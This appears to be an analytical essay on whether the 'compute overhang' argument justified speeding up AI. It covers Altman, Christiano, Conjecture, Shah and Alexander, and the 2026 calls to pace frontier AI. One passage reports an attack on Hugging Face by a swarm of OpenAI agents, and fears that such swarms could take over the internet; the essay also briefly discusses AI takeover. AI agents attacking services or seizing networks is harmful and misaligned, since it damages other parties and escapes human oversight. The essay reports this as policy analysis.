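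New chips are only one reason developers can run more AI each year. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* calls a 40-fold yearly fall in the cost of a given level of intelligence a reasonable estimate for recent years. The world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Together these would let developers run about 130 times as many copies of an equally capable system as the year before, with most of the increase coming from cheaper operation. This slightly weakens Lovely's charge, since Altman's purchases add less to the deployment overhang than better methods do. It weakens Altman's 2023 argument more, because scarce chips can hardly keep takeoff slow if each does 40 times as much work a year later.

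OpenAI also acknowledged that other overhangs had grown, and called the gap between what AI can do and how most people use it "immense". In December 2026, Rodriguez argued for slowing down on similar grounds in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, since today's models could still transform science and medicine even if nobody built a better one. Advancing capabilities early may use up idle chips, but in this case it has widened the gap between what AI can do and how people use it.

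By early 2026 Altman no longer expected the slow takeoff he had hoped for in his footnote. "It's going to be a faster takeoff than I originally thought," he said at Express Adda, an Indian interview series, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*. He called the faster pace stressful and attributed it to OpenAI's use of AI in its own research. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026) places the conversation in New Delhi in February, alongside an international AI summit.

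Short timelines with a fast takeoff fall in a different quadrant of Altman's 2023 diagram. His remark was an impression, and a later takeoff might have been even faster. OpenAI had also warned in 2023 that even a transition that started slowly would probably move quickly in its final stages. But Altman gave the cause as AI that speeds up AI research. An early start does not prevent that, and more chips would strengthen it.

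### The calls to pace AI

Support for advancing AI quickly weakened inside the AI companies during 2026. In July, OpenAI researchers were among those who signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that one of them, Leo Gao, likened an explosion in AI's abilities to a runaway nuclear reaction. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer.

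On September 12 Amodei called for the whole industry to slow its gains in capability. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents had shown how misaligned systems could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

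1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own staff. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Altman replied that he agreed and that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks.

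Amodei still thinks that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. He compares studying the risks in the models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are so informative that one or two extra years before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

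This is Christiano's view that time near the danger is worth more, plus the conclusion that the valuable time has arrived. It also fits what OpenAI wrote in 2023, when the company foresaw slowing down "at critical junctures". Later that year, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies might agree on a maximum yearly growth in capability. So a person can consistently have favoured speed then and favour restraint now. Soares would dispute the premise, since he thought researchers already had years of work to do on the models of 2023.

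Altman's other forecast, that short timelines make coordination easier, has had a mixed test. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) lists the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as supporters of a slowdown, but they had no common plan for one. Consumers sued four of the companies over an alleged illegal agreement to slow down. Hadshar and Lintz had hoped to keep a small group of Western leaders, and by late 2026 Chinese companies were only six or seven months behind, by the estimate in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*

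### Overhang in the 2026 debate

Critics of a slowdown hardly mentioned overhang, which OpenAI had once given as a reason to start early. Those quoted by WKAR worried about market power, antitrust law and China. Nick Frosst of the Canadian AI company Cohere said a coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the companies with the most computing power. Hsiao (2026) wrote in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race* that a slowdown could also ease the AI companies' financial strain, though public evidence did not show that this was their motive.

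The nearest thing to an overhang objection came from the policy writer Anton Leicht, who in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) called it a blunder to halt AI and resume later in a worse position. That could include having a stock of unused chips, but it could equally mean a lost lead. Leicht thought pacing was different because it means choosing a speed and adjusting it. Thompson used the word "overhang" in 2026, but for abilities that customers had not caught up with, and a slower pace would help reduce that kind of overhang.

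This is probably partly because the proposals no longer involve a full stop. The forecaster Daniel Eth, quoted by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compared a pause to braking, and pacing to not fitting a rocket engine to a car already going 65 miles an hour. Supporters of a full pause had also answered the overhang objection earlier. They argued that a pause has failed if it ends before the safety problem is solved, and that the overhang is a reason to check a proposal's numbers rather than reject it. That is a fair answer to people who treat the overhang argument as decisive, but it means the numbers have to be checked.

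In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the disclosures. A cap would move chips from capabilities research to customers and safety work. In their example, a company that puts 64% of its computing power into capabilities research cuts that share to about a fifth. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI's abilities by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover unless governments use it to put something more durable in place.

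Such a cap keeps the chips in use, and all of them remain available for research when it ends. If it ended overnight, the company in the example could raise its research share from 15% back to 64%, a 4.3-fold jump. That equals about 11 months of growth at the normal rate for training runs, which is fivefold a year. The plan could lose most of the year it gained unless regulators raised the cap in steps.

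ChinaTalk uses the same mathematics to argue that slowing down would set the United States back less than people think, since each step in capability takes several times more computing power than the one before. At fivefold yearly growth, a company that gives up half its computing power falls only about five months behind, and it regains only about five months if it gets that half back. Anyone who accepts this argument should also accept that the overhang created by a slowdown would be modest.

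Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but suggested that companies could hold new abilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Like a ban on releases, this would mainly enlarge the awareness overhang.

| Way of slowing down | What builds up | How fast it could come out |
|---|---|---|
| Cap the share of computing power that goes to research | Chips that serve customers for now | Within weeks, if the cap ends at once |
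| Hold finished models back | Abilities that the public has not seen | On the day of release |
| Investors pay for fewer data centres | Very little, because fewer chips exist | Slowly, as factories expand again |

Investors may bring about the last of these without any agreement. In October 2026 the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on AI infrastructure through 2030, as much as Altman had reportedly sought for chips, and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. The stock market crashed in November. In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) expect data centres to grow more slowly and developers to turn to useful applications. That would shrink two overhangs, since companies would have fewer chips to divert and customers would have time to catch up with existing models.

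## Is the argument a rationalisation for acceleration?

Altman warned about a compute overhang in 2023 and a year later was seeking trillions of dollars to build chips, so critics suspected that the warning had been an excuse. Complaints of this kind usually mix three charges:

- **Error:** the argument is false, for example because a backlog comes out too slowly to do harm.
- **Rationalisation:** people believe the argument because it lets them carry on with what they already wanted to do.
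- **Pretext:** people use the argument without believing it.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. Christiano thinks overhangs make faster progress considerably less harmful than it looks. Yet in the comments on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, he wrote that OpenAI, which gives altruistic reasons for speeding up AI, is probably bad for existential safety on balance, though he did not think the case against the company was clear-cut.

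### What a motive can show

People who stand to gain from faster AI development can still be right about the overhang, just as a roofer who stands to gain from a repair can be right that the roof leaks. Checking their claim means looking at the factories and budgets that determine whether chips pile up during a freeze.

A person's motive affects how much their endorsement should count as evidence. Suppose a reader gives the overhang argument a 30% chance of being right. An AI executive would endorse it 90% of the time if it were right and 80% of the time if it were wrong, because it suits the company either way. The executive's endorsement should raise the reader's confidence only to about 33%. If a researcher with nothing to gain would endorse it 60% of the time if it were right and 20% of the time if it were wrong, that researcher's endorsement should raise the reader's confidence from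 30% to about 56%.

The executive's word is nearly worthless here, but it does not count against the argument. The reader has to judge the argument without it.

### Conjecture's demand for overwhelming evidence

Conjecture made a detailed version of the rationalisation charge in February 2023. It held that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of unaligned AGI causing a catastrophe should regard speeding it up as obviously bad. Most people accept that obviously bad acts such as theft are sometimes necessary, but they want unusually good evidence first. Conjecture thought the evidence for advancing AI should meet an even higher standard, for these reasons:

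1. Advancing AI brings investment, publications and prestige, while alignment work brings much less.
2. People therefore find arguments for advancing AI faster and more easily than arguments against it.
3. Any one group can push AI forward without asking the others, so it happens more often than it should.
4. A merely convincing argument is therefore not enough, and the case should be overwhelming.

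Conjecture did not accuse Christiano or Shah of bad faith, and praised both for stating their positions in public.

One reader asked why not take the chance on AGI if the world without it has a greater than 11% chance of catastrophe, for example from nuclear terrorism or engineered diseases. The answer depends heavily on the period the 11% covers, which the reader did not give. Spread over a century, it comes to about a tenth of a percentage point a year, so delaying AGI by a year would add very little danger from other causes.

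Shah thought it was false that safety researchers had searched harder for arguments for advancing capabilities than for arguments against it. He could name only a few paragraphs by Christiano, a short comment of his own and a short post by someone else that made the case to them for advancing capabilities, while the case for slowing down had much longer essays behind it. He also pointed out that saying others would soon do the same work is only a claim that advancing AI does little harm, not an argument for doing it. He later remembered two more arguments for haste, that geopolitics may get worse and that AGI might help with other threats to humanity, but he still thought more effort had gone into the arguments for caution.

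Conjecture answered that alignment researchers belong to the wider world too, and that many work at AI companies and care about status there. Shah replied that their own community influences them far more, which is why they believe in a substantial chance of catastrophe though most other people find the idea silly. He would not have objected to a warning that researchers in places where capabilities work has high status may be biased towards it.

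Shah seems to have been right about the forums in early 2023. But Conjecture published its essay on February 15, and nine days later OpenAI included the overhang argument in its strategy statement. After that, a company with far more money than any alignment group had a reason to develop the argument.

Searching harder for arguments on one side doesn't make any of them wrong, but it can leave the rebuttals undiscovered. Suppose each side has ten good arguments to find, and people have found nine for speed and three for caution. Counting them would be misleading, and some of the seven missing arguments for caution might answer some of the nine for speed. This is a good reason to look harder for objections to the overhang argument, but not to reject it before anyone has found them.

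Shah had not noticed the incentives Conjecture described at either place he had worked, DeepMind's alignment team and CHAI, an academic research centre. He listed other things that influence alignment researchers, such as discomfort at contributing to a danger to humanity, peer pressure to avoid capabilities work, and a liking for mathematical puzzles. The commenter who had joined OpenAI did feel such incentives, since capabilities work was easier to get funded and carried more prestige outside the safety community. This commenter also badly wanted to be wrong about the danger, and tried not to let that wish determine their view.

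Two people's accounts of their own motives are weak evidence, especially since people often don't notice what biases them. But Shah's list shows that critics of acceleration have incentives too. If safety researchers lose standing among their friends by defending capabilities work, some of them will find the arguments against it more convincing than they should.

**Acting alone.** The claim that single groups act too often is Conjecture's best, because it holds even if everyone is sincere. Suppose a project would do slightly more harm than good, and each of ten groups has a 10% chance of mistakenly concluding the opposite. If any one of them can go ahead, the chance that at least one does is

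1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

To bring that back down to 10%, each group would have to keep its own chance of error to about 1%. This assumes that the groups err independently, and alignment researchers who read the same forums probably don't. If they all make the same mistakes, ten groups are hardly more dangerous than one. Still, if only one group thinks a project is safe, it should ask why the others declined.

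**How high the bar should be.** None of this establishes that the evidence must be overwhelming. Let H be the harm of speeding AI up when that turns out to be a mistake, and B the benefit when it turns out to be right. Going ahead is worthwhile if the probability p of being right satisfies

p > H / (H + B).

If the harm and the benefit are equal, p has to exceed 50%. If the harm is nine times the benefit, p has to exceed 90%, which one could fairly call overwhelming. Conjecture's standard therefore depends on an estimate of H and B that Conjecture did not give. Shah made this complaint when the commenter from OpenAI proposed extra scrutiny for any plan to close an overhang. He wanted people to argue that such plans do more harm than good, instead of asserting it and then talking about burdens of proof. Christiano likewise asked critics to explain their reasoning to the companies and the public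 rather than restate the conclusion "louder and with stronger moral language".

Conjecture also wrote that it engaged on equal terms with the arguments for advancing AI mostly for practical reasons, because the community would not react well otherwise. If Conjecture followed this view consistently, it could discount any argument for acceleration, sound or not, without examining it.

### Who has to prove what

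*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a forum post from August 2023, applies another version of the burden of proof to pauses. It separates two claims that people often blur. The first is that a pause does harm, because the overhang it creates outweighs the time it gains. The second is only that a pause helps less than it first seems to. The first claim requires an indirect effect to be larger than the direct one, which the post accepts sometimes happens but argues people should start out doubting.

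Suppose AI gains one point of capability a year for ten years on a steady path, while on a paused path it gains nothing for nine years and then all ten points in the tenth. If AI becomes dangerous at ten points, both paths get there in year 10, and the pause has only deprived people of practice with real systems. If it becomes dangerous at seven, the steady path gets there in year 7 and the paused path in about year 9.7. If the pause builds up a backlog of only five points and progress then returns to one point a year, the paused path doesn't reach ten points until year 15. The argument that a pause does harm holds only if reality is close to the first case and lessons from weaker systems still apply to dangerous ones.

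Some supporters of a pause have since turned this doubt into a rule that anyone who raises an overhang against a proposal must show that it matters for that proposal. They suspect that many who raise it are rationalising a wish to go faster. The rule is sensible when the claim is that a pause does harm, but too strict when the claim is that a pause helps less than it seems to, since on almost any estimate developers would recover some of the lost time.

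*In favor of accelerating problems you're trying to solve*, an April 2023 reply to Conjecture, rejects the idea that holding back is the safe default. It cites Prohibition, which increased organised crime, and forest services whose aggressive firefighting made extremely large fires more likely. The post recommends speeding up only the kinds of AI that prompt enough adaptation in society to outweigh the danger they add. Its model case is Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, which alerted people to faked pictures without bringing AGI noticeably closer.

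The same writer defended acceleration but suspected OpenAI of pursuing it for profit, because the company kept its best models closed and showed the public only well-behaved versions. A reader replied that the strategy would work only if people knew at what level AI becomes dangerous and could all stop just short of it. Defenders of a pause don't know where the danger begins either, but a wrong guess would do less harm in their case, because stopping too early leaves room to correct it.

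### The charge against executives

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the overhang argument fails on its merits and that Altman adopted it in 2023 as an excuse for OpenAI to rush. They think his later rush to build computing hardware showed that it was only an excuse. *If Anyone Builds It* calls this a decent case study in how AI executives will use any argument that might serve their purposes, and advises readers not to give an argument extra credit just because an executive made it.

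That advice is right, and the evidence supports nothing stronger. Altman's chip plans conflict with his stated reason for wanting short timelines, but he may have changed his mind, believed the argument without thinking through what it implied for chips, or thought that others would build the chips regardless. One case is not enough to distinguish these explanations from insincerity. Yudkowsky and Soares give their reasons for rejecting the argument before they discuss Altman, so their case against it does not depend on whether he was sincere.

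### Alexander's oil company

Scott Alexander considered the same possibilities soon after OpenAI published its statement. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he imagines ExxonMobil announcing that preventing climate change is its core value. The company has consulted the leading environmentalists and promises to do everything they ask once climate change becomes a real threat, but it will keep selling oil until then. An environmentalist would be touched, and would then wonder who decides when the threat has become real. The company might be lying, or it might be honest but so biased by its business that it keeps waiting for a final proof that never arrives.

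Alexander admits that the comparison with climate change is unfair in one respect. Each half-degree of warming does damage, whereas a chatbot may do little harm until AI passes some threshold. He answers that even harmless chatbots can shorten the time left for alignment research. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had moved their date for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031, which would leave alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty, though he thinks the forecasters overreacted. He also notes that a company that wanted society to adapt step by step would wait until people had adjusted to one system before releasing the next, which OpenAI was not doing.

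Before discussing motives, he set out better arguments for haste than OpenAI had published, including a fuller version of the overhang argument. He thought any such plan needs an early speed-up to gain time later, that later time to be much more valuable, and everyone involved to behave well when it comes. He doubted all three. Companies that thought they had a lead had lost it within months, and one alignment researcher told him that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier but no longer did.

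His condition about behaviour makes sincerity relevant to whether the argument is true, because the value of later time depends partly on what AI companies do with it. Suppose slower progress later recovers half the time lost to a speed-up, so that a later year has to be worth two present years for the speed-up to break even. If a later year is worth three present years when the companies use it for safety, and only one when they use it to sell more products, there must be at least a 50% chance that they will use it for safety. Evidence that executives do not believe what they say lowers that chance. This weakens the claim that the extra time would do much good, though it has no bearing on how fast chips accumulate.

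Alexander suggested making the promises more specific. OpenAI's charter already said that it would stop competing with another safety-conscious project that came close to AGI, and gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. He asked who would judge the odds, and wanted firm rules set in advance so that the company could not change its criteria later. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 and Altman's support for pacing are more than the oil company in Alexander's comparison had done.

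### Testing for a sincere use

Motives are hard to see, but people who take the overhang argument seriously, rather than merely finding it useful, usually say which kind of overhang they mean and roughly how large it is. They can also say when the argument would stop applying, and they accept its conclusions even when these are unwelcome.

| Test | Christiano | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Names the kind of overhang | Yes, public awareness and training budgets | Yes, computing power |
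| Gives numbers | Yes, though he calls many of them guesses | None in the 2023 statement |
| Says when the argument stops holding | Yes, around GPT-3 | Only that limits on computing power may be important "at some point" |
| Accepts unwelcome conclusions | Mostly | Not on chips, but he endorsed pacing in 2026 |

The charge of rationalisation fits Christiano poorly. He conceded that faster progress had probably become harmful and, in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, that critics of the ChatGPT release had a reasonable case. He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, but its plan of building advanced AI to make it safer made him uneasy enough that he would not take part.

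But a sceptic might notice two things in Christiano's record. He places the turning point in 2020, just as his own work on RLHF at OpenAI ended, so most of that work counts as acceptable. Habryka also complained that RLHF's defenders had changed their reasons. He recalled them saying earlier that their work might well not happen without them and would not matter much commercially. After ChatGPT, they said that others would have done it anyway. Christiano answered that his own position had not changed, and Habryka allowed that he might be misremembering.

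The tests are therefore better at detecting a pretext than a rationalisation. Someone who sincerely believes a convenient argument can pass all of them, because the bias may be in their estimates. One check is to compare estimates by people whose biases probably run in opposite directions. Christiano was defending his own research, and Habryka had opposed it for years. The middles of their ranges for how much ChatGPT shortened timelines differ about fivefold, a serious disagreement but a much smaller one than their opening exchange suggested.

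Altman's argument is weakest on numbers. OpenAI was making one of the largest bets in the industry and had the staff to build a quantitative model, though a footnote in a strategy statement was not the place for it. Even a rough estimate of how much a five-year delay would enlarge the compute overhang would have let outsiders check whether buying more chips made the overhang worse.

Critics should quantify their claims too. Conjecture offered a sketch of a curve and one example about investment. When Shah asked for equations, it replied that more of them would not be a good use of its time, since nobody had a detailed enough model of progress. But if nobody can estimate the effect of a speed-up, nobody can meet Conjecture's standard of overwhelming evidence that one is safe, so the standard amounts to a ban on deliberate acceleration. Conjecture may want such a ban, and there are respectable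 arguments for one, but it would then have to defend the ban directly, including what safety researchers would lose.

Yudkowsky and Soares also give no estimate of how much time an overhang could take away or give back. Their main objection, that alignment is too far from solved for anyone to race, depends less on such figures. But it still requires judging how much researchers would achieve in the years that slower progress would give them, which Christiano also had to guess.
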